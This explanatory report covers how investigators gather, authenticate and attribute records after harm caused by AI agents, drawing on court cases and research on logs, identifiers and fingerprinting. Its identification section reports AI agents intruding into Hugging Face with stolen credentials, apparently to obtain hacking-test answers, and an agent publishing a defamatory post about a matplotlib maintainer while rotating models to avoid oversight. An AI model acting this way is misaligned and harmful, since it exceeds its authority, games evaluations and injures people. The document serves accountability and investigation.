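| Model version and settings | Developer, integrator | The vendor puts a new model behind the same name, or retires the old one | Which system acted | That it would do the same again, since outputs vary by chance |
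| Permissions | Deployer, integrator | The next change overwrites them, unless the software keeps a history | What the agent could reach, and who gave it access | That anyone understood the risk |
| Approval records | Deployer | Slowly in business software, quickly in chat | That a person approved a step | That the person read it first |
| Safety-filter alerts | Developer, integrator | Often within weeks | That the system raised a warning before the harm | That anybody saw the warning |
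| Evaluation results | Developer, outside testers | Reports last for years, raw outputs much less | Which dangers the company had already found | That one of those dangers caused this harm |
| Internal messages | Every company involved, and employees' phones | Within days, if the app deletes automatically | Who knew what, and who decided | The whole discussion, since people also talk in corridors |

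In the refund case, an investigator with only the trace would see an agent paying fraudsters and might blame the integrator that built it. The permissions history might show that the shop had raised the payment limit the week before. Approval records could show whether a manager had agreed to the change, though a manager who approves two hundred payments in an afternoon has probably not checked each one.

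*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing records are too coarse to trace harm to those responsible, because companies design them to catch the failure of one component at a time. An agent may cause harm by combining several add-ons that each passed a safety review. The paper calls for records of what each party contributed and what it could reasonably have foreseen. Foreseeability would be judged by what a well-informed company in the same position would have anticipated, so that nobody gains by keeping poor documentation. Software cannot log foreseeability automatically, so it has to be established from dated test results, warnings and messages.

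Sometimes the company holds the only copy of the records. Anthropic, for example, discovered break-ins by its own models in test records that no outsider could have searched.

### Showing that a record is genuine

A court also needs a reason to believe that a record is what the party producing it claims. Traditionally, the party provides a chain of custody, which documents who held the evidence and whether anyone altered it. For a hard disk, this means noting who removed it, when, where it went next and who opened it. Investigators work on a copy, because starting a computer can change the data on its disk.

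Investigators can also check digital files by hashing them. A hash function converts a file of any size into a short string of characters (64 in the common SHA-256 method). If someone changes even one comma in the file, the string will be completely different. An investigator who records the hash on the day of collection can recalculate it before trial, and a match shows that the file has not changed since. Since 2017, American federal courts have accepted a qualified person's written certificate, usually based on a hash comparison, in place of live testimony that a copy is accurate. But hashing cannot detect changes made before the first hash was recorded, such as an employee's edits to a log the day before the investigator hashed it.

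For material on the open internet, many investigators follow the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley first released in 2020. The collector saves the web address, the page's source code, a full image of the page, and any embedded video or pictures, along with their metadata about time and device. The collector also records their own name, the time of capture and a hash. Investigators then check who posted the item, whether its technical data are consistent, and whether its content fits what else is known. These steps suit AI cases well because victims often bring a screenshot of a chatbot's reply, which is easy to forge. A shared link, the account's export file or the vendor's server copy is much better evidence.

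The Yugoslavia tribunal had to authenticate evidence in far worse condition. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured the town of Srebrenica and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. Soldiers of the mainly Muslim Bosnian army had been listening to the Serb officers' radio links. An operator taped each conversation, replayed it, and wrote it down in a notebook, marking the words he could not catch. A colleague typed up the text and sent it to headquarters. The units were short of tapes and recorded over most of them, so for most calls only the notebooks and typed reports survived. Defence lawyers pointed out that an enemy army had made these records and that most could not be checked against the original recordings.

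Prosecutors supported the intercepts with several independent checks. They called operators to explain how they had worked and how they recognised voices after months of listening, and compared the notebooks with the typed versions. Sometimes two units at different sites had written down the same call, and their texts agreed closely. Investigators also matched details in the calls to captured Bosnian Serb army documents and to aerial photographs. In 2001, the judges in General Radislav Krstić's case accepted that the intercepts were generally reliable, and judges in later Srebrenica trials relied on them too.

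One of these calls became important linkage evidence against Krstić. On 15 July, a senior security officer said in a call to Krstić that he still had 3,500 "parcels" to distribute. The trial judges concluded that the parcels were prisoners and that "distribute" meant kill. They had to interpret the words using everything else they knew about that day, because proving the transcript genuine did not establish what the words meant.

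The same method works when an AI company's raw logs are gone but a summary remains. The developer, the cloud host and the victim each keep separate logs, and a payment or intrusion that appears in all three at the same second is hard to dispute. The Bosnian operators could testify about what they had heard, but in an AI case software writes the logs, so the useful witness is the engineer who knows what the logging system leaves out. AI cases also differ because the party that keeps the records is often the defendant.

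### Logs that reveal tampering

Engineers can reduce this last problem before anything goes wrong. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, object that companies build most logs for debugging, so nobody can prove from them who made an entry, which entry came first or that the log is complete. Their design, which also has a component for working out causes, is meant for groups of agents and robots from different vendors. Its record works like this:

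1. Each agent or person signs every message with a secret digital key. Others can check the signature, but cannot produce it without the key.
2. Each message cites the hashes of the earlier messages it responds to.
3. At regular intervals, the recorder hashes the messages, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one value remains. This value, the Merkle root, depends on every message in the batch.
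4. The recorder signs the root and links it to the previous batch, so that changing an old entry would change every value after it.
5. The vendor, the operator, the insurer and the regulator all keep copies of the roots.

If the operator later rewrites an entry, the root no longer matches the copies that others hold. If the operator deletes an entry, later messages still refer to it, so everyone can see that it is missing.

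The guarantees depend on assumptions that investigators should check in each case. Du and Chen assume that nobody steals a key, and that agents influence each other only through the recorded channel. A phone call between two managers, or a change in the room that one robot makes and another reacts to, leaves no entry. An insider with a valid key can also sign a false entry. The system will preserve it, but the signature tells an investigator whom to question. Even without this system, it helps if a company takes the simpler step of sending a copy of its logs, or just their hashes, to an outside party every hour.

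### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Du and Chen describe the logging duty in the European Union's AI Act as already in force. It has not started yet. The Act would have imposed its main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them through amendments that took effect in July 2026, mainly because technical standards were late. The new start dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and border control.
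- **2 August 2028** for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts.

Three articles deal with records. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after sale, or supervising its use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those records must include at least the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not mention tamper-evidence or specifically require prompts or tool calls to be recorded.

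Article 19 covers the provider, the Act's term for the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. Datenschutz notizen, a German data protection site, explains that the provider must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The provider must also explain to the deployer how to collect and read them, and give authorities access on request. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same six-month minimum for deployers. Both retention duties apply only to logs under the company's control, and a deployer that uses a system on someone else's servers may control very few.

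These duties do not apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date, or to new copies of the same model, unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The refund agent would probably not be high-risk.

Six months is also short compared with the time a claimant has to sue, which under the Product Liability Directive is generally three years after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The amendments could help by allowing the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, to order companies it supervises to retain data and documents. These companies include those that build a system on their own general-purpose model. But the office can use this power only to check compliance with the Act, and an injured person cannot invoke it.

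### Benavides v. Tesla

The longest public dispute over records of this kind arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on, which steers the car and controls its speed. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

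Neither side disputed the crash, but the plaintiffs had to show what Autopilot had detected. The best evidence was a package of video and sensor data that Tesla calls a collision snapshot. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car sent the snapshot to Tesla within moments. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do.

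About two months later, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some files and told him they were corrupted. Riso testified at the trial that a Tesla lawyer had told him he did not need a subpoena and had dictated his letter requesting data. According to the news site Electrek (2025), the lawyer worded the letter to leave out the snapshot.

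Benavides Leon's family sued in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla said it had found the front camera's video and some diagnostic logs. It said it had then searched its indexes for the numbers identifying the car's computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

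In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two computers, which the police had kept for five years. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what was there. A hacker advising the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, objected strongly because the unit might start updating its software and overwrite the evidence. After long negotiations, he worked from a forensic copy. In October he found the data marked for deletion within minutes, and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

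The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the defect as proved, alleging that the company had hidden the data and tried to destroy it. A software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team had testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. Bloom refused both requests in April 2025. Sanctions that severe are available only if one side acted wilfully or in bad faith, the other side suffered real prejudice, and no lesser penalty would be enough. She found that Tesla had been negligent but that there was not enough evidence that it had deliberately withheld the data. She also noted that, with three months left before trial, the plaintiffs had everything they had asked for. She ordered Tesla to pay their costs of obtaining and testing the data.

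The hacker turned the snapshot into a video of what the car had registered, and the jury watched it. The car detected the parked Tahoe from about 170 feet away, which at 62 miles an hour is just under two seconds before impact, and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, a little over one second before impact. It then planned a path straight through the Tahoe. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla thought the video helped its own case by showing that a driver watching the road would have had time to react.

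In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible and the driver, McGee, 67%. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million in total. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

Tesla asked for a new trial or a lower award, arguing that the evidence about missing data was irrelevant and had misled the jury, according to *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (Condon, 2025). Someone familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably affected the verdict significantly. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her view that the trial evidence "more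 than supports" it.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

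The finding of "willful" violations by Tesla comes from a different case, in a Florida state court, although the same Electrek article gives the impression that Bloom sanctioned Tesla for them in October 2025. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that in the state case Tesla handed over 123,000 pages of reports, photographs and videos four days before a hearing on its conduct, nearly two years after the orders to produce them. The state judge ruled that Tesla had deliberately disregarded those orders.

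The Benavides plaintiffs succeeded partly by luck, because the police had stored the computers for five years, nothing had overwritten the file, and a specialist was able to read it. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could no longer recover such data from a new crash.

### Disclosure orders and presumptions

Bloom's ruling reflects American judges' general reluctance to decide a case on missing evidence. If a party permanently loses electronic records, the federal rules require a judge to find that it meant to deprive its opponent of them before telling jurors to assume that the records were unfavourable to it. A company that was merely careless therefore avoids the worst penalty.

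The EU's Product Liability Directive is more favourable to claimants. Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must require the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, within what is necessary and proportionate. The court may order measures to protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which matters for AI systems because their raw logs may run to millions of lines. Defendants can also request evidence from claimants.

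Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| A defect | The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use |
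| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
| A defect, a causal link, or both | Even after disclosure, technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the missing element is likely |

The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions. Even so, a claimant who had requested the Tesla snapshot under Article 9 and not received it would have had a strong argument for presuming a defect, without having to show that Tesla acted in bad faith. Courts will have to decide whether a company "fails to disclose" data that it honestly cannot find. If an honest but unsuccessful search is a valid excuse, companies will benefit from keeping badly organised archives, so there is a good case for reading the article strictly.

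The second presumption links the directive to the AI Act because, under the directive's preamble, a product breaches mandatory safety rules if it lacks a legally required means of logging its operation. The AI Act does not require logging capability until December 2027, so until then claimants will have to find a logging duty in another law. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the shop in the refund case could not use Article 9 to get the integrator's logs.

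### The Kenyatta case

Criminal prosecutors cannot rely on presumptions like these. More than 1,100 people died in the violence after Kenya's December 2007 election. The International Criminal Court charged Uhuru Kenyatta, then a senior politician, with crimes against humanity, alleging that he helped organise and finance revenge attacks by the Mungiki, a criminal group. The attacks were well documented, but prosecutors depended heavily on insiders' accounts of meetings and payments to link Kenyatta to them.

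The prosecutors lost those witnesses. In March 2013 they dropped the charges against a co-accused, Francis Muthaura, after a key witness withdrew part of his account and admitted taking bribes. That December they told the judges that another witness now refused to testify and that a third had admitted lying about a crucial event. To replace the testimony, they pressed the Kenyan government for documents, including the bank, tax, company, land and telephone records of Kenyatta, who was by then Kenya's president. The government supplied only some of what they wanted, the judges refused a further delay, and in December 2014 the prosecutor withdrew the charges against him. In 2016 the court found that Kenya had failed to cooperate.

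We don't know how much those records would have proved. Kenyatta always denied the charges, and his lawyers argued that the case failed because the charges were false. The judges blamed both the government and the prosecution, and their criticism of the prosecution was partly justified. Prosecutors first requested the financial records in April 2012 but did not ask the judges to take action against Kenya until November 2013, when witnesses were already withdrawing. AI investigators should therefore demand logs early, even while their witnesses seem reliable.

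Records are in some ways easier to get from companies than from governments. A national court can fine a company, order a search of its offices or rule against it, while the International Criminal Court has no police and could only refer Kenya to the court's member states. But AI records disappear faster than land registers, and an investigator who waits nineteen months will often find that they are gone.

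### Insiders and whistleblowers

An insider can tell investigators which records exist, what the company calls them and who attended the meeting where it decided to release the product. Without this help, a request for records may miss the right file, as Riso's did. Insiders can also explain euphemisms such as "parcels".

Insiders are often implicated themselves, which makes their testimony harder to trust. Momir Nikolić, a Bosnian Serb security officer, pleaded guilty to his part in the Srebrenica crimes in 2003 and agreed to testify against other officers. While negotiating the deal, he claimed to have ordered killings at a warehouse in the village of Kravica. He later admitted that he had made this up to secure the agreement. The judges treated his testimony with caution and looked for other evidence to support it. At an AI company, an engineer who fears being sued has reasons to blame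 a manager, and one who was dismissed may hold a grudge. Others have a financial interest because they own shares in the company or a competitor.

Employees who speak up also take risks, and the law protects them unevenly. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids large AI developers from punishing employees for reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An employee of the refund shop would have to look for protection in general employment law. Contracts can also discourage people from speaking up. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company.

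Investigators should take an insider's account early, separate what the person saw from what colleagues said, and use it mainly to find documents and logs that can confirm it. In Benavides, the Tesla technician swore that he had not switched on the Autopilot computer during the police visit. Data from the computer showed that it had been transmitting that day, and Tesla withdrew his testimony.

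## Identifying the system and the people behind it

By 16 July 2026, Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 actions from an intrusion into its servers, which it had stopped earlier that week, and had worked out which credentials the intruders had touched. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, apparently built on software for security research. But the company did not know which model powered the agents or who had started them. It could not tell whether the model was a commercial one whose safeguards had been bypassed or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run without the developer's knowledge.

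Identification involves three questions, each needing its own evidence: which model acted, which account or agent run it acted through, and which person or organisation started it. A popular model has millions of users, so knowing its name barely narrows down who was responsible. An account's owner may have lost control of it. A person who admits to running an agent may not know which model produced a particular message, because some agents switch between several.

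### Tracing the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's logs recorded what the intruders did on its machines, but not the instructions given to the agents. Commands sent to a server also do not identify the model that wrote them. Following the account names would have led an investigator to uninvolved people, because the agents had used login details that those people had left exposed on the internet. OpenAI (2026) later counted four such accounts on four other services, not including those of Hugging Face's users.

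Hugging Face also had some evidence that most victims lack. While stopping the intrusion, it recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine they had been using. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later timeline, in which it matched those logs to its own to reconstruct the events of 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face inferred from the logs that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test of hacking ability. It published that inference only after OpenAI had come forward, so it is unclear how much of it the logs alone would have supported.

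Commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the logs because their safety filters could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from a person planning one. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. Investigators who expect to analyse similar material should have such a model ready.

The answer came from OpenAI, which at first thought it might be another victim. According to its technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. (The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July.) On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to odd activity in their research systems. The staff linked it to a test of hacking ability but saw no connection with Hugging Face. Earlier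 warnings inside the company are also relevant to what it knew.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on a third company's service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in. It added that it had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account during its investigation. OpenAI announced the next day that its models were responsible.

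The credentials alone were modest evidence, because two unrelated intruders can steal the same key. OpenAI's report says only that, given the match, the companies might have been investigating the same incident. The credentials, server name and shared storage account together make coincidence very unlikely. The files from the third-party account were decisive because OpenAI could compare them with Hugging Face's list of stolen credentials. Hugging Face had the server's name in its evidence, but the name could help only if someone recognised it.

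Everyone had to rely on OpenAI to find out which model had acted. According to its records, two were involved. An internal research model, which only a few staff could use, did most of the damage, including the main chain of actions against Hugging Face. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, did some of the rest. One of them, for example, copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI's first statement described the internal model as "pre-release". A week later, the company explained that it had never intended to release the model, which Hugging Face could not have learned from its logs.

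They could not easily have separated the agent runs either. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). Many of them shared credentials and picked up where others had stopped. Many separate runs therefore looked to the victim like one campaign, and to learn what instructions led to a given act, an investigator has to find the right trace among them.

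This identification depended on OpenAI investigating itself and admitting to the intrusion. OpenAI had an interest in how the incident was presented, but it had no obvious reason to admit to the intrusion falsely, and it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour separately. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face, which had reported the break-in to the police, would have needed investigators to trace the server name and demand subscriber records from the third-party service. Those records might have led to the uninvolved person whose account the agents had used. A deliberate attacker would probably also have emptied the account before investigators reached it.

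### Phones and their users in the Ayyash case

The Special Tribunal for Lebanon had to identify people from their devices without any confession. On 14 February 2005, a suicide bomber in Beirut killed the former prime minister Rafik Hariri and 21 other people. Prosecutors charged members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement and political party. Al Arabiya's *Two guilty of 2005 Hariri slaying on appeal UN tribunal* (2022) reports that the evidence against the four men in the final trial consisted almost entirely of mobile phone records. These records showed which phone had called which, when, and through which mast, but contained no sound or text.

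Investigators worked from the phones to the people in roughly four steps:

1. **Find the suspicious phones.** They looked for phones that had moved with Hariri in the weeks before his death or had been active near the scene. Several turned out to belong to groups whose members mostly called each other. One group fell silent for good minutes before the explosion.
2. **Find a companion phone.** A man with a secret phone usually carries an ordinary one as well. Investigators searched for personal phones that kept connecting to the same masts as a secret phone at about the same times, and that never appeared too far away for one person to be carrying both.
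3. **Name the user of the ordinary phone.** Calls to relatives, subscriber papers and the place where the phone spent its nights all help with this.
4. **Show what the user was doing.** Prosecutors still had to prove that he knew of the plot and meant to help it.

The trial judges gave their verdict on 18 August 2020, after considering 297 witnesses and 3,135 exhibits, according to the American Society of International Law. They convicted Salim Ayyash on five counts, including conspiracy to commit a terrorist act and the intentional homicide of Hariri, and acquitted Hassan Merhi, Hussein Oneissi and Assad Sabra. The phones also did much to prove Ayyash's role, since they had followed Hariri and had been in the area of the attack. The evidence against Oneissi fell short at the fourth step because, according to the Lebanese news site The961, the judges saw a link between him and the phone networks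 but too little proof of intent.

Prosecutors accused Merhi and Oneissi of helping to arrange a false claim of responsibility for the bombing, and appealed when both men were acquitted. In the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Appeal Judgment* (2022), five judges unanimously convicted them. Cyprus Mail's *Lebanon tribunal convicts another two men for 2005 Hariri bombing* (2022) reports that the appeal judges thought the trial judges had assessed the circumstantial evidence wrongly. Two of the facts that mattered, quoted in Naharnet's *STL Reverses Acquittals of Merhi and Oneissi in Hariri Case*, were that both men's phones exchanged many calls with a third phone in the hours after the killing, and that both men later discarded their phones at the same time. Either fact alone could be innocent, but together they suggest that the men were following a plan.

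Two panels of judges thus reached opposite verdicts on largely the same phone records. The last step, inferring the purpose of a device's user, therefore calls for caution even where the earlier steps are sound. The tribunal also tried all four men in absentia, so their lawyers could challenge the prosecution's inferences but could not get another explanation of the calls from their clients.

The obvious defence objection was that someone other than the owner may have been using the phone, since people lend, share and lose phones. A mast can also serve a wide area, so two colleagues who travel together may leave almost the same records as one man with two phones. The prosecution's reply depends on how long the pattern lasts and how private it is. A companion phone is strong evidence if it matches for months, including at night and on holidays, and its user rings his wife on it, but not if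 it matches only over a few working days.

The same objection applies to an AI account, and investigators can answer it in a similar way. The account that runs a harmful agent may share a payment card, a recovery e-mail address or a home internet connection with an ordinary account in somebody's real name. The best matches are on details a person would have no reason to fake.

However, simultaneous activity in distant places does not rule anyone out when AI agents are involved. One man could not have been carrying two phones that were active in Tripoli and Beirut in the same minute, but he could run a hundred copies of an agent in as many data centres. Agents also do not sleep, so their activity lacks the nightly pause that often reveals where a suspect lives.

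### The matplotlib incident

In February 2026, anyone could see which account had attacked Scott Shambaugh, but not who was behind it. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting program. An account named crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offered him a small improvement, which Willison (2026) describes as clearly AI-generated. After Shambaugh turned it down, the AI agent using the account, which called itself MJ Rathbun, published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice.

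The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that users install on their own computers, so no company had a central record of who was running it (Krebs on Security, 2026). Shambaugh investigated it himself and published his findings on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

Shambaugh downloaded the account's public activity with help from a reader. The account had been active at regular intervals for 59 hours without a break, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and had published the attack about eight hours in. No human works like that, so this is good evidence that software was doing the work. It is weaker evidence that nobody was directing the software, since a person can give an agent one instruction and leave it running. Shambaugh also analysed the times of day at which the agent was most active, but because it was often replying to other people, he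 concluded that the pattern mostly reflected when Americans were awake.

He asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if need be, and to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. An impostor could not post from those accounts. The test proves only who controlled the account on the day of posting, so an investigator would still have to find out who controlled it on the day of the attack.

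Someone came forward anonymously in the middle of the month and posted a statement on the agent's blog. The operator described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. It had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and it switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* points out that the operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

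An anonymous statement like this is poor evidence. The Shamblog's copy contains the words "I did tell it what to say", presumably with a "not" missing, and nobody can be cross-examined about it. The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality, which included lines such as "Don't stand down." The file largely matched a version that the agent had posted, but the operator controlled both.

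Shambaugh set out three explanations and put odds on them:

| Explanation | His odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote the post without instruction or approval | 75% | The 59 hours of activity; long, researched posts that came too fast for a human; an operator whose spelling, and even apostrophes, differ from the agent's |
| The operator ordered or approved the post | 20% | The operator could send messages throughout, waited days to come forward, and may have invented the account of events |
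| A human wrote it and pretended to be an agent | 5% | No agent had done this before, and people had posed as agents elsewhere |

The victim estimated the odds himself, though he seems to have been fair to the operator. His only records of the agent's activity were its actions on GitHub. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) uses the incident as a test case for American injury law and proposes that courts rely mainly on the log of exchanges between the human and the agent. That log would probably show which explanation is right, but only the operator has a complete copy, and each model provider has at most a fragment.

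A lawsuit could have gone further, because American courts let a claimant sue an unnamed defendant and then seek an order making a website disclose the email and internet addresses behind an account. The model providers would also have billing records. Shambaugh noticed some clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt. He asked GitHub to keep the account's history online, which is the right first step for anyone in his position.

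### Agent identifiers and signed delegation

Shambaugh also called for rules that would make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners. Engineers have proposed several ways to do this, and the table shows how well each works in the two situations investigators find hardest. It also includes model fingerprinting, a method meant to recognise a model from its behaviour.

| Technique | What it can establish | If the model is open-weight | If somebody has stolen credentials |
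|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which agent run acted, and whom to contact about it | The operator can leave it out | The identifier may belong to an innocent party |
| Signed delegation | Which user authorised the agent, and for what | It still works, but only if the operator chooses to use it | The signature is valid and names the victim of the theft |
| Model fingerprint | Which model probably acted | It may name the model, but thousands of people may run it | It is unaffected, but says nothing about the user |

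*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes a unique identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session or one agent working on a task. A website or an investigator could use it, like an aircraft's registration number, to look up the system's developer and deployer, any safety certificates and earlier incidents. In the refund case, the bank could have found out within minutes which agent was sending the payments and phoned someone who could stop it.

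A bare number is easy to copy or invent, so it needs a digital signature like the one described in the previous step. Some companies already sign their agents' traffic. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, signs its web requests, and a website can check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. A valid signature proves that the request came through OpenAI's service, but it does not identify the customer, whom only OpenAI can look up.

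Signed delegation would add the customer. South and colleagues set out a design in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), building on the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. It works like this:

1. A service that knows the user, such as an employer, issues a signed digital token confirming who the user is.
2. The agent has a token of its own, which describes the system.
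3. The user authorises a further token that joins the first two and states what the agent may do and for how long.
4. A shop or bank that receives a request checks the signatures and refuses anything outside those limits.

With such a system, the payment company in the refund case might have seen that the employee had authorised refunds of up to £50, and refused the rest. If it had paid anyway, the tokens would show who had authorised what, but not whether the employee had understood the limits or whether the agent had misread the task.

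A correctly designed signature is practically impossible to forge, so published error rates are of little use here. But a stolen key defeats the scheme, as it does with signed logs, and the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion used other people's credentials in much this way. Tokens that expire within minutes and keys locked inside hardware reduce the risk, but an agent that takes over the user's whole computer can still use the hardware to sign.

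The other weakness of identifiers is that operators may not register. The operator of MJ Rathbun wanted to stay anonymous, so they would have had no reason to. Websites could turn away unidentified agents, but an agent using an ordinary browser can pass for a person, and a rule strict enough to stop it would also require every human visitor to prove who they are. That would be a heavy burden, particularly for dissidents and whistleblowers. Identifiers will therefore work best between businesses, where neither side is hiding and the dispute is about which of several known companies ran the agent.

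### Model fingerprinting

If nobody has attached an identifier, an investigator can try to recognise the model from the way it writes. LLMmap (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) is a tool that sends a system a short series of carefully chosen prompts and compares the replies with those of known models. It identified 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy, using as few as eight exchanges.

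Investigators can also work from text that the model has already produced. Sun and colleagues, in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), trained a classifier on replies from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the correct source for 97.1% of new replies, compared with 20% for guessing. The models were distinguishable by their habitual vocabulary and phrasing, and much of the signal remained after another model reworded or translated the text.

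These high accuracy figures come from tests in which the model that wrote the text was always among the possible answers. A classifier that chooses among five models will attribute text from a sixth to one of those five. The published accuracy can also be misleading when the suspected model is rare. Suppose a test correctly flags 95% of texts from one model and wrongly flags 5% of texts from all others. If that model powers one in twenty agents on a website, half of the flagged texts will come from other models.

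Practical obstacles are at least as serious. LLMmap works only if the agent still answers questions, and after an intrusion the agent is usually gone. Hugging Face had thousands of commands to study, but commands show much less of a model's style than chatbot replies do. MJ Rathbun wrote plenty of prose, but its operator switched between models, so correctly identifying the model behind one post would not establish which model wrote the next. Further training can also change the patterns in a model's output, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model.

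Developers can add a fingerprint to a model before releasing it. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), Xu and colleagues trained models to give a secret reply to a secret prompt, and the models still gave it after a good deal of later training by others. This helps a developer who suspects that a rival has copied its model. It is less useful after an incident, because someone must still be able to prompt the agent, and the fingerprint doesn't distinguish one copy of the model from another.

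Investigators should check which model was used, even when a supplier's invoice names one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the output of Meta's open-weight Llama models with the output of models that commercial services sold under the same names. In 11 of 31 cases, the output differed measurably from that of Meta's own version. The suppliers might have compressed the model to save money or changed a setting. In trials with models that the researchers had deliberately altered, the test typically caught about 77% of the changes, so a supplier that passes may still have served something different.

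A court should not name a defendant based on a fingerprint alone. Fingerprints are most useful in the first days after an incident, when several companies might hold the logs and each deletes them on a schedule. The investigator can use a probable match to decide which developer to send the first preservation letter, and that developer's records can then confirm or refute the match.

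## Reconstructing what caused the harm

Once the records show which agent run acted, the investigator has to prove that its actions caused the harm and that each party's choices contributed. The main evidence is the trace, which may list hundreds of steps without distinguishing the few that mattered. An ordinary program usually stops with an error message where it fails, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that an AI agent can fail silently. The effects of a bad early decision may appear only many steps later.

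### From trace to timeline

The investigator merges the trace with the other records into one timeline, marks each point where a person or the agent could have acted differently, and asks what would have happened if they had. The table shows this analysis for the refund case, with invented details.

| Time | Event | Record | Would a different choice have saved the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | A manager at the shop raises the payment limit from £50 to £500 | Permissions history | Most of it, because nearly all the false claims were for more than £50 |
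| 22:00 | The employee tells the agent to clear the backlog overnight | Trace | Perhaps, if the request had mentioned checking returns |
| 22:04 | The agent starts accepting a customer's e-mail as proof that goods came back | Trace | Probably |
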